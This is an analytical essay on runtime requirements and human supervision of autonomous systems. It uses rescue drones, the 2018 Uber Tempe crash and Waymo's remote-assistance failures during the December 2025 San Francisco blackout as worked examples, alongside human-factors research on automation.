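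A monitor for R, the requirement that the drone get home before its battery runs out, would report a violation when the drone was already in the water. A monitor for the assumption that wind takes no more than 2 m/s off the drone's speed could raise the alarm while the drone was still close enough to return. The idea spread widely, and *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 109 papers from 2003 to 2013 and found that adapting a running system to its requirements was the activity researchers studied most.

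Monitoring detects a failure but does not determine which requirement to relax. Whittle and colleagues designed a language for that purpose in *RELAX* (2009). Engineers decide whether the system must always satisfy each requirement. Those it must always satisfy keep the word SHALL and stay unchanged, and the engineers may loosen the rest. In Alice's office, the original requirement was for synchronisation to begin the moment she enters and repeat every 30 minutes. The relaxed version requires it to begin "AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER Alice enters the room" and repeat at intervals "AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO" 30 minutes. The engineers also list the conditions that matter, the sensors that can detect them, and how to infer the conditions from the sensor readings.

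The language is based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. Probability would give the chance that synchronisation starts within a minute, but not the degree to which a minute counts as early. A drone's requirements might include "The drone SHALL send an image AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO once a second", which would let it send images less often when the data link weakens. The requirement for a minimum distance between drones would use SHALL without a modifier, so it could not be loosened in this way.

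Chopra's criticism of RELAX is persuasive. A programmer could interpret "as early as possible" as two minutes or four hours, and the customer could never show that the system had broken the requirement. He insists that a requirement be falsifiable, meaning that an observer could tell when the system had violated it. Engineers can keep most of the flexibility by adding a limit, such as requiring the drone to send images as close as possible to once a second and at least once every five seconds. Chopra accepts ranges like this, and his own example is a room that must stay between 18 and 24 degrees, which still gives the controller freedom.

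In 2010 Pete Sawyer, Nelly Bencomo and colleagues proposed that a running system should store its requirements as data it can inspect, instead of leaving them in design documents. The drone's knowledge base might contain this entry: "Get home before the battery runs out. Currently satisfied. Depends on a headwind below 7 m/s. Takes priority over searching, but not over keeping a confirmed victim in view." When the headwind reaches 7 m/s, the software can look up which requirement is at risk and what it may give up to protect that requirement.

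A year later, Vítor Souza and colleagues introduced awareness requirements, which are requirements about how well the system meets its other requirements. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call such requirements meta-requirements. A drone team might have the awareness requirement "In each hour of flight, the drones must meet their image-rate requirement at least 95 percent of the time." A link that keeps failing would then trigger a response, but one lost image would not. The requirement needs the words "in each hour" because, as Chopra shows, a percentage with no period is impossible to check, since the system could always make up the shortfall later.

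All these methods work only if someone has named the requirement and the relevant conditions beforehand. They help with changing values and with conflicts that the engineers could rank in advance, but they would not help the frightened swimmer.

### Software that writes new functions

Chopra wrote in 2012 that "a system cannot adapt to a contingency it was not built to handle". Language models have made this claim harder to defend. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes a program that gains new functions when a user asks for something it cannot do. A group of AI agents writes the missing function and installs it without a restart or a developer's help. Over 11 tasks, 51 of 55 runs succeeded on the first attempt.

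*ReqEvolve* (2026) adds a step in which the software interprets the user's request as a set of requirements before generating code, and concludes that this structured analysis was fundamental to good results. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) suggests that language models with up-to-date information about the situation could also revise an adaptive system's requirements during operation and accept users' preferences in ordinary language.

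A possible reply draws on Chopra's paper, in which he accuses some earlier researchers of confusing a system's requirements with its users' input. On this view, a request for a new function is only input, and the requirement was always that the program should build what its users ask for. The reply is consistent, but it saves the principle by making the requirement so broad that a tester would have little to check. In practice, the program has acquired a capability that no engineer specified.

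That does not make the method ready for a drone, because it failed in four of 55 runs, or about one in 14. If a new function fails, an office user can ask again, but a drone that installs a faulty tracking function over a river may not get a second attempt. Drone researchers have recently been more cautious. Nelson and colleagues keep the safety limits fixed and let only the requested movement vary, while RAVEN's language model only advises the operator.

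### Are these only instances of old rules?

Chopra argues that engineers can describe all adaptation in the traditional terms of W, S and R. They identify several sets of assumptions that might hold and write a specification for each. A controller monitors conditions and switches to the specification whose assumptions hold. The drone would have one specification for calm air and another for a headwind, but its requirement would stay the same.

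If the requirement should change with the situation, the engineers can write one larger requirement that includes the rules for normal conditions, the rules for emergencies, and when each set applies. Chopra proves that a system that switches between requirements in this way is equivalent to one that only switches specifications, because the engineers can move the description of the situation into W. Neither system reasons about requirements, since the engineers did that beforehand. Chopra thinks it absurd to suppose that a solution could reason about the problem it solves.

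He is right about rules whose values arrive during flight. The drone that turns back earlier in a headwind is following the same requirement as before. Calling the new turning point a runtime requirement is misleading if it suggests that the rule itself is new, but it does no harm as a reminder to designers that the drone or the operator must receive the number in time.

Conflicts fit his account less well. In Chopra's scheme, the customer says which sets of requirements are acceptable, and the engineer chooses one set and builds a system to meet all of it. If that proves impossible, they agree on a different set. There is no time to do this when a drone is over a neighbour's garden with 15 percent charge. Engineers can rank the rules beforehand, and often should. But a ranking that puts property above payload may be right when the drone is carrying a food parcel and wrong when it is carrying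 a defibrillator.

Chopra's account is weakest where nobody foresaw the situation. If none of the prepared assumptions match the world, his controller "continues to operate in the current state". In the case of the frightened swimmer, the drone keeps following him. Chopra's remedy is sound engineering, in which designers study what might happen and prepare for the contingencies that are worth the effort. This is good advice, but designers who follow it will still leave some contingencies out.

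Chopra does not consider the operator. He disputes that machines reason about their own requirements, and he assumes that the people who can do so have finished before the system starts. In human-on-the-loop supervision, one of those people is still involved while the system runs. The incident commander knows what the mission is for and can say, while the drone is in the air, that keeping the man calm now matters more than keeping him in view. The commander is then doing requirements engineering, in the ordinary sense, at runtime. Chopra's argument about machines may be correct, but it does not apply to this case.

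### Would better elicitation have found them?

Requirements engineers call finding out what people need "elicitation". A sceptic could say that the swimmer's panic was predictable, and that an hour of elicitation with an experienced river rescuer would have identified it before the mission.

There is good evidence that specifications omit predictable needs. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. Of 448 further requirements from 19 other sources, 412 fitted an existing subcategory. But only one of the 448 dealt with recovery from a failure, three with starting or restarting the system, and four with overriding it or shutting it down. None required a decision aid to indicate when a problem was beyond its capabilities. Among the 61 requirements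 for emergency response, none concerned failure recovery, restarting or override.

Engineers know that robots fail, so unpredictable missions don't explain these omissions. The figures may exaggerate the gap, because the second collection came largely from research papers, whose writers didn't need to produce a complete specification. The first collection, which included more formal standards, had 11 requirements for failure recovery and 11 for override. Still, a team that compared its draft with the 21 subcategories would notice if it had left out what happens when the drone breaks down.

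A checklist cannot show how people behave under pressure. In *MOMUx*, presented in August 2026, Olesk, Russell Bernal and Cleland-Huang look for missing requirements by watching people make mistakes in a simulator. Twelve teams supervised groups of drones while the platform recorded their behaviour on a timeline. The researchers identified 35 short events in which operators lost track of the situation or failed to coordinate, and derived 24 new or clarified requirements from them. Their stated aim is to find "unknown unknowns" before they cause an accident. The Notre Dame group has also used a template of questions about how people and drones should work together, first for search and rescue and then for a structural fire.

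These methods considerably weaken the argument for runtime requirements. Some cases that look unforeseeable are cases that nobody asked about, and calling them runtime requirements could become an excuse for poor preparation. In the simulator study, only 12 teams produced two dozen additions or clarifications to the requirements, which gives some idea of how much remains to be found. A good test of the method would be to count the events that first appeared with the last few teams. If that number fell towards zero, design-time work could probably catch most problems of that type.

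Even when engineers use a simulator to elicit requirements, they cannot know the wind speed on the day of the mission or be sure that the simulator includes everything that will matter. For example, a simulated victim panics only if someone thought to program that behavior.

### Who has checked it, and who may approve it?

A requirement that emerges during a flight has not gone through the same reviews and tests as the others. *SACRE* (Zavala, Franch and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen even with a rule as simple as turning on a car's wipers when it rains. Machine learning uses sensor data to revise what the car should count as rain. If a drone revised its definition of poor visibility in the same way, the wording of the rule "fly lower in poor visibility" would stay the same, but the drone would begin to descend in conditions that no tester had tried. The paper lists verifying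 new contexts at runtime as one of the field's open challenges.

The best available approach is to verify the limits on a requirement before the mission and let its content vary within them. Nelson and colleagues do this with operator commands. Because they cannot test every request in every place, they rely on testing the software that checks requests, and each accepted movement stays within 5 metres of a recorded anchor point. They have tried the method only in an initial laboratory study. The checker also depends on assumptions, such as an accurate terrain map. If the map omits a power line, the drone may approve a path through it, so the drone must also refuse requests when its confidence in the map is too low.

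Limits of this kind suit small movements, but they are much harder to set safely for a decision such as abandoning the search, where either choice could lead to a death. Whoever makes such a decision can at least state it so that others can check whether it was carried out. "Climb to 40 metres and stay there until the boat arrives" passes Chopra's test. Some of the advice in Hernandez and Cleland-Huang's prison scenario, such as to "remain strictly aware" of the distance, fails it because no observer could tell whether the operator had complied.

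Authority is a separate problem from verification. Chopra complains that an engineer who interprets "quickly" as two days has made a business decision that the customer should have made. Software that resolves a conflict in flight may similarly make a decision that belongs to the incident commander, with less time for anyone to object. An operator may also exceed their authority, for instance by keeping a drone in the air after its permission has expired.

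The three kinds of case need different approvals. When the drone fills in the wind speed, the people who approved the formula have already approved the result, within the range they tested. When two rules conflict, designers can name in advance who may choose between them, and should check that this person has authority over both. The incident commander might accept a claim for a damaged lawn, but could not waive a flight ban over a prison. When nobody foresaw the situation, designers can only specify who takes charge and how far that person's powers extend.

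Existing specifications give designers only modest help with this. In Mavridou and colleagues' second collection, 16 of the 448 requirements set out who is responsible for what, and 4 of those came from emergency response. The experts they interviewed also questioned the assumption that control always passes from person to robot, since a robot may need to take over briefly when a person makes an error or runs out of time. This makes it more important to settle the order of authority before take-off. If the commander is on another call and the operator is unsure who may approve a landing on the lawn, the drone will run out of battery in five minutes and come down wherever its last instruction has taken it.

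## Whether the operator can act in time

Settling who may approve a landing on the lawn helps only if that person can answer before the battery runs out. Any intervention has to satisfy an inequality:

notice + understand + decide + transmit + act < time to harm

Each term is a length of time, and the clock starts at the first sign of the problem. "Act" covers the machine's response as well as the operator's, so for a car it includes the seconds of braking. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which a person's action can prevent the harm. It equals the time to harm minus the machine's response time, and the operator has to notice, understand, decide and send the command within it.

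Suppose the drone that is tracking the victim has five minutes of charge left, and a replacement needs three minutes to fly out. The operator has two minutes to send the replacement. An operator who spends the first 90 seconds on the radio has 30 seconds left to see the warning, choose a drone and dispatch it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the road, the operator often has a few seconds to act. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

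| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing detected | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
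| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back any braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The local police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would stop from 43 mph in about 20 metres, roughly its distance from the point of impact 1.1 seconds before the collision. The operator therefore had about 4.5 seconds after the radar's first detection to brake in time, and she looked up just after that. This estimate is generous, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and she could not see what the radar had found.

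She reacted fairly quickly after that. She began to steer about one second after looking up and braked at about 1.7 seconds, after the car had hit the pedestrian. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control within 3 seconds of the system warning her that it was disengaging. In the crash, the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. Her reaction times are only one person's, but they suggest that a warning at the first detection could have been early enough.

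The software was late partly because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it changed the pedestrian's classification from "vehicle" to "other", it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also was not designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the operator to deal with emergencies, but the software did not alert her when one began.

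Sounding the alarm earlier would not have solved this. At 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software had classified the object it detected as a vehicle in another lane, and an alarm for every such object would sound almost constantly. The better remedy is to predict people's movements correctly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

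The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off while the software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds of the window, which is longer than the operator took to start steering but shorter than she took to brake. Automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real results would probably have been worse. Still, when the window is this short, automatic braking is a much better fallback than a person.

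The NTSB told the Senate that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip. An attentive operator might well have prevented the crash, since investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the car's video suggests. But she would have had to act without help from the software, which tracked the pedestrian for over four seconds before it detected an emergency.

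### Remote helpers

Robotaxis and driverless trucks have nobody in the driver's seat, so their makers try not to let safety depend on a quick human answer. Interiano explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no reply from a remote specialist.

Most of the delay comes from the person rather than the data link. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A car at 45 mph travels 10 metres during the half-second round trip to staff abroad. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey that the average time from a car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, a car at 45 mph travels 100 metres. McNamara accordingly writes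 that these requests are not meant to help the car avoid collisions, which it must do by itself.

When remote helpers each serve many vehicles, the inequality must also include the time a vehicle waits for a helper to become free. This wait is usually close to zero, but it has no upper limit.

### When the machine acts faster than the person

An operator can act in time and still be overridden by a machine that repeats its action faster. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes of 2018 and 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX flight-control program called MCAS wrongly calculated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, and kept pushing the nose down. Cleland-Huang and colleagues write that nobody had designed the system to detect a struggle between pilot and software, and that the faster side will often win such a conflict.

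A drone flying over a sunlit river can end up in the water even if the operator's earlier corrections all came in time. Suppose the drone is 10 metres up when reflections trigger an emergency landing, and it sinks at 1 metre per second. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice and order a climb, by which time the drone has fallen to 4 metres. It climbs 5 metres before the autopilot resumes control, and the reflections trigger another landing from 9 metres. The next landings start from 8, 7 and 6 metres. On the fifth, the drone reaches the water just as the operator's command arrives.

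The first four interventions satisfied the inequality, but each left the operator one second less for the next. Designers therefore have to check the whole sequence of corrections as well as each one individually. They could break the cycle by, for instance, restricting the drone's autonomy after the second reversal in a minute, but they would be assuming that the operator is right. That is likely if the drone is reacting to reflections, but unlikely if a motor is failing.

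The two braking systems in the Tempe car posed a similar problem. Volvo had not designed the brake controller to prioritize commands if both systems sent one, and their radars could also interfere with each other. Switching off Volvo's system prevented these conflicts but also removed a safeguard that might have saved the pedestrian's life.

Robotaxi companies generally let the car override advice from remote staff. A Waymo car can reject a remote agent's advice, and Zoox told Senator Markey that its vehicles will not act on guidance that conflicts with their surroundings. This makes sense because remote staff always see the scene slightly late. The risk is that the car rejects every suggestion and stays where it is. Tesla allows remote staff to drive its cars directly as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels little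 more than 2 metres in half a second, so a person has time to react.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one operator can handle, called the fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

Fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise, is N ÷ I + 1. N is the neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. I is the interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on a machine when it needs attention. While one machine runs unattended for N minutes, the operator can attend to N ÷ I others, and the 1 counts the first machine. With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, the fan-out is 11.

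Eleven drones would keep the operator busy every minute, since each needs 1 minute in every 11. The figure also assumes that the drones need attention neatly in turn. A common correction adds the waiting time, W, to the interaction time:

fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1

Waiting includes the time a drone spends in the queue and the time the operator needs to work out what that drone has been doing. If waiting adds 2 minutes to the 1-minute interaction time, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4. Without any waiting, doubling the interaction time to 2 minutes would reduce the fan-out only to 6.

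The correction treats the waiting time as fixed, but the wait depends on how many machines there are and whether they need help at the same time. The formula can therefore give a limit that is reasonable on an ordinary day but badly wrong during an emergency.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

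When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, who do not watch the cars. Software assigns the question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. McNamara writes that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before an agent answers. A US-based team handles collisions and deals with the police.

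Human agents who see a car only when it sends a request for help cannot catch a mistake that its software has not detected, so they are out of the loop during ordinary driving.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities commission that the cars wait until an agent deals with such a request, so the agent was in the loop for those crossings.

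### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but Waymo's cars operated without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began to recall some of them because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had the cars park or return to the depots.

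Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

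Some accounts misreport these numbers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority also counts more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. The 1,500 figure counts stops, not vehicles, and there were nearly two stops per car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. The company bears some blame for the confusion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission on 9 January that the figures might be trade secrets, and it published them only three weeks later.

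At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials said that stalled Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers had to move two more. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts the dispatchers' total time on the phone with Waymo at nearly three hours.

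Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so this backup failed at the same time as the main system. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, admitted that the company had not performed well. Waymo's representatives would not say what the ratio of agents to cars on the road was, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or how many extra staff it had hired for surges. One supervisor objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second of delay matters little to a car that has been waiting for several minutes.

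Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. This fits the timeline, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. However, the cars were also deliberately designed to wait indefinitely for an answer, and better management would only have made that matter less often.

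### Enough agents on average

Whether one agent for every 43 cars was too few depends on how often the cars need an answer and how long each answer takes. Waymo has published neither figure, so the request rates and handling times below are illustrative.

Suppose each car needs a human answer about once every 30 minutes, and an agent takes 30 seconds to give it. By the first fan-out formula, each agent could handle 61 cars, so 70 agents could handle 4,270. The 3,000 cars would send about 100 requests a minute and keep about 50 of them busy. If the requests arrive independently, about 1 in 200 would have to wait.

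Suppose that dark signals in San Francisco produce 500 extra requests. The table compares the effect of these requests arriving evenly over an hour with the effect of them all arriving at once. It assumes that any agent can answer any request and that agents answer requests in order of arrival.

| | Spread over an hour | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests in the hour | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Average number of agents busy | 54 of 70 | 54 of 70 |
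| Longest wait | Several seconds | About 3.6 minutes |
| Requests that wait more than 2 minutes | None | About 770 |
| Time to clear the queue | No lasting queue | 12.5 minutes |

The hourly averages are the same in both columns. But 70 agents can answer only 140 requests a minute, so 220 of the 500 extra requests wait more than two minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving at 100 a minute and join the back of the queue, and about 550 of those also wait more than two minutes. If agents serve all cities from one pool, most of the long waits fall on cars far from the blackout.

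Staffing for average demand works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because their requests are usually spread out over time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but even a very good forecast for Saturdays at 5 p.m. would not predict a blackout caused by a substation fire.

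The real surge was probably worse than this example, because it lasted longer and waiting cars can create more requests. A car that stops at an intersection holds up traffic and puts other cars in unusual situations, so they may request help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that cannot move until they have dealt with the one in front of it. Smith was speculating about the cause, and he wrote most of his comments before Waymo published its explanation, but his point about the order of answers applies to any fleet whose cars can block one another.

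Hiring enough agents for the peak is not realistic. To answer all 500 extra requests immediately, Waymo would need about 550 agents on duty in this example, and 500 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests or to make waiting less harmful.

### Letting cars ask less often

Waymo has done some of both. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert goes off when these requests surge, which should let the company act sooner than it did in December. Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system and improved its staffing for major incidents. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary, a sensible precaution because it works whatever causes the surge.

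Having the car ask for confirmation less often is probably the most effective of these changes, but it removes a safety check. Waymo introduced the confirmations in its early days to make sure the car chose safely. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the choice as either playing it safe and perhaps obstructing traffic, or driving through so that other cars can move.

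In principle, a car should ask when

chance that the answer prevents a bad crossing × harm of a bad crossing > expected wait × cost of each minute spent waiting

On a quiet evening, a car waits only a few seconds for an agent's answer, so asking before it crosses is worthwhile even if the agent almost always says yes. A blackout can increase both the harm from waiting and the risk of crossing without a check. When the queue is long, the harm from waiting may be many times larger, which seems to favour letting cars go without asking. But the crossings are also riskier, because other drivers behave erratically and police officers direct traffic by hand at some intersections, so a car that asks less gives up checks when it most needs them.

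How much this matters depends on how often the agents said no. If the cars would have made a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 crossings without help, the 7,000 crossings that day would have included seven such mistakes. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the confirmations would have done more harm than good. The public cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth because, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, none of the seven companies that answered Markey's questions disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

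Later events show that errors in both directions are still a problem. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended its San Francisco service on 18 November after cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked intersections. A marker for blackouts does not help cars deal with floods. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another recall that month, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs the traffic. That recall may be unrelated to the blackout update, but it concerns a judgment that cars have to make more often when the lights are out.

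A third option is for the car to still ask the agent but behave differently while it waits. Smith has long argued that a car should not count as having reached a safe state if it has stopped in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. In the industry's classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, and he thinks a car that pauses in traffic arguably belongs in level 3. A better rule might be that if the agent doesn't answer within 20 seconds, the car clears the intersection and parks. A parked car can wait an hour without delaying an ambulance, though there may be nowhere to park on a crowded street.

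The same calculation applies to a single operator on a riverbank. Suppose doubtful sightings usually arise once every ten minutes and each takes 30 seconds to judge, so they occupy 5 percent of the operator's time. Then five drones fly into the same fog, and each raises a doubtful sighting within a few seconds. If the drones wait one minute before they fall back on their own rule, the operator can answer two of them in time. The other three will act, or fail to act, without a human decision. Testing one drone at a time would never reveal this problem.

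## What the operator notices and understands

An operator who has time to intervene may still not do so. They may miss the problem, misread it, trust the machine when it is wrong, or no longer know how to do the job by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of these failures in process plants and aircraft. Its starting point is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

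Bainbridge considered part of this job impossible. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the designers chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whether the operator should overrule it when they disagree. The problem is smaller when the operator has independent information, such as a radio report that the missing man is safe.

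### Watching for something rare

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from 1950 onwards to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm itself stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

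Five drones that each send one image a second produce 18,000 images an hour, nearly all of empty water. If the operator had to look at them all, a search would easily exceed the half-hour limit.

The limit applies to displays on which little happens, but supervision is not always so uneventful. Studies of drivers who supervise partly automated cars disagree, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and some found that drivers' mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

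Automation can also hide the signs that an attentive operator would look for. Bainbridge calls this camouflage: a controller compensates for a growing fault, so nothing looks wrong until it can no longer compensate. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight controller drives it harder and the drone stays level. The operator sees a normal flight until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge recommends that the automation monitor how hard it is compensating and make its failures obvious.

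### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge noticed that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building up predictions and decisions they would need later. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has none of these and must act on very little information.

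Endsley and Kiris tested this idea in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that applies rules taken from human experts. They had varying amounts of control over the decisions, and then the system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

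A follow-up with 30 participants, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task for them.

Researchers later pooled such experiments by degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the term with alarms. An alarm that identifies a specific problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals that something is wrong, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve results while the automation works and worsen them when it fails.

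Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
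| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. In two of the 11 experiments, one of them the 1999 follow-up, awareness rose with automation. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

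The meta-analysis suggests that automation should stop short of choosing the action. In six experiments, the automation analysed information in one version and chose the action in another. This change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance. The correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems for letting software interpret the drone's images and leaving the operator to decide what to do about them.

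### Do experts suffer from it?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

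Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck, but the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so it would be expected to help them deal with the valve. They also objected that the crews' awareness was tested by asking them which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a difference. The crews' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

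The first objection matters most for drone operators. If a drone's motor fails and the software correctly reports it, more automation will probably help. But if the software has classified a swimmer as a log, the laboratory results are the better guide, because the software itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown how far the effect extends to real work. In another reply, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in complex systems at all. They would rather derive design principles from studies of complex systems.

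### One person and many drones

Recent experiments have tested people monitoring drones, but none lasted long enough to test vigilance. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people across two studies watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

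When the number of drones changed by two between clips, accuracy hardly changed, but workload depended on the direction of the change. Compared with people for whom the number had stayed the same, those whose previous clip had shown two more drones generally found the current clip equally or more demanding, while those whose previous clip had shown two fewer found it equally or less demanding. With changes of eight or more, this difference in workload faded, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease.

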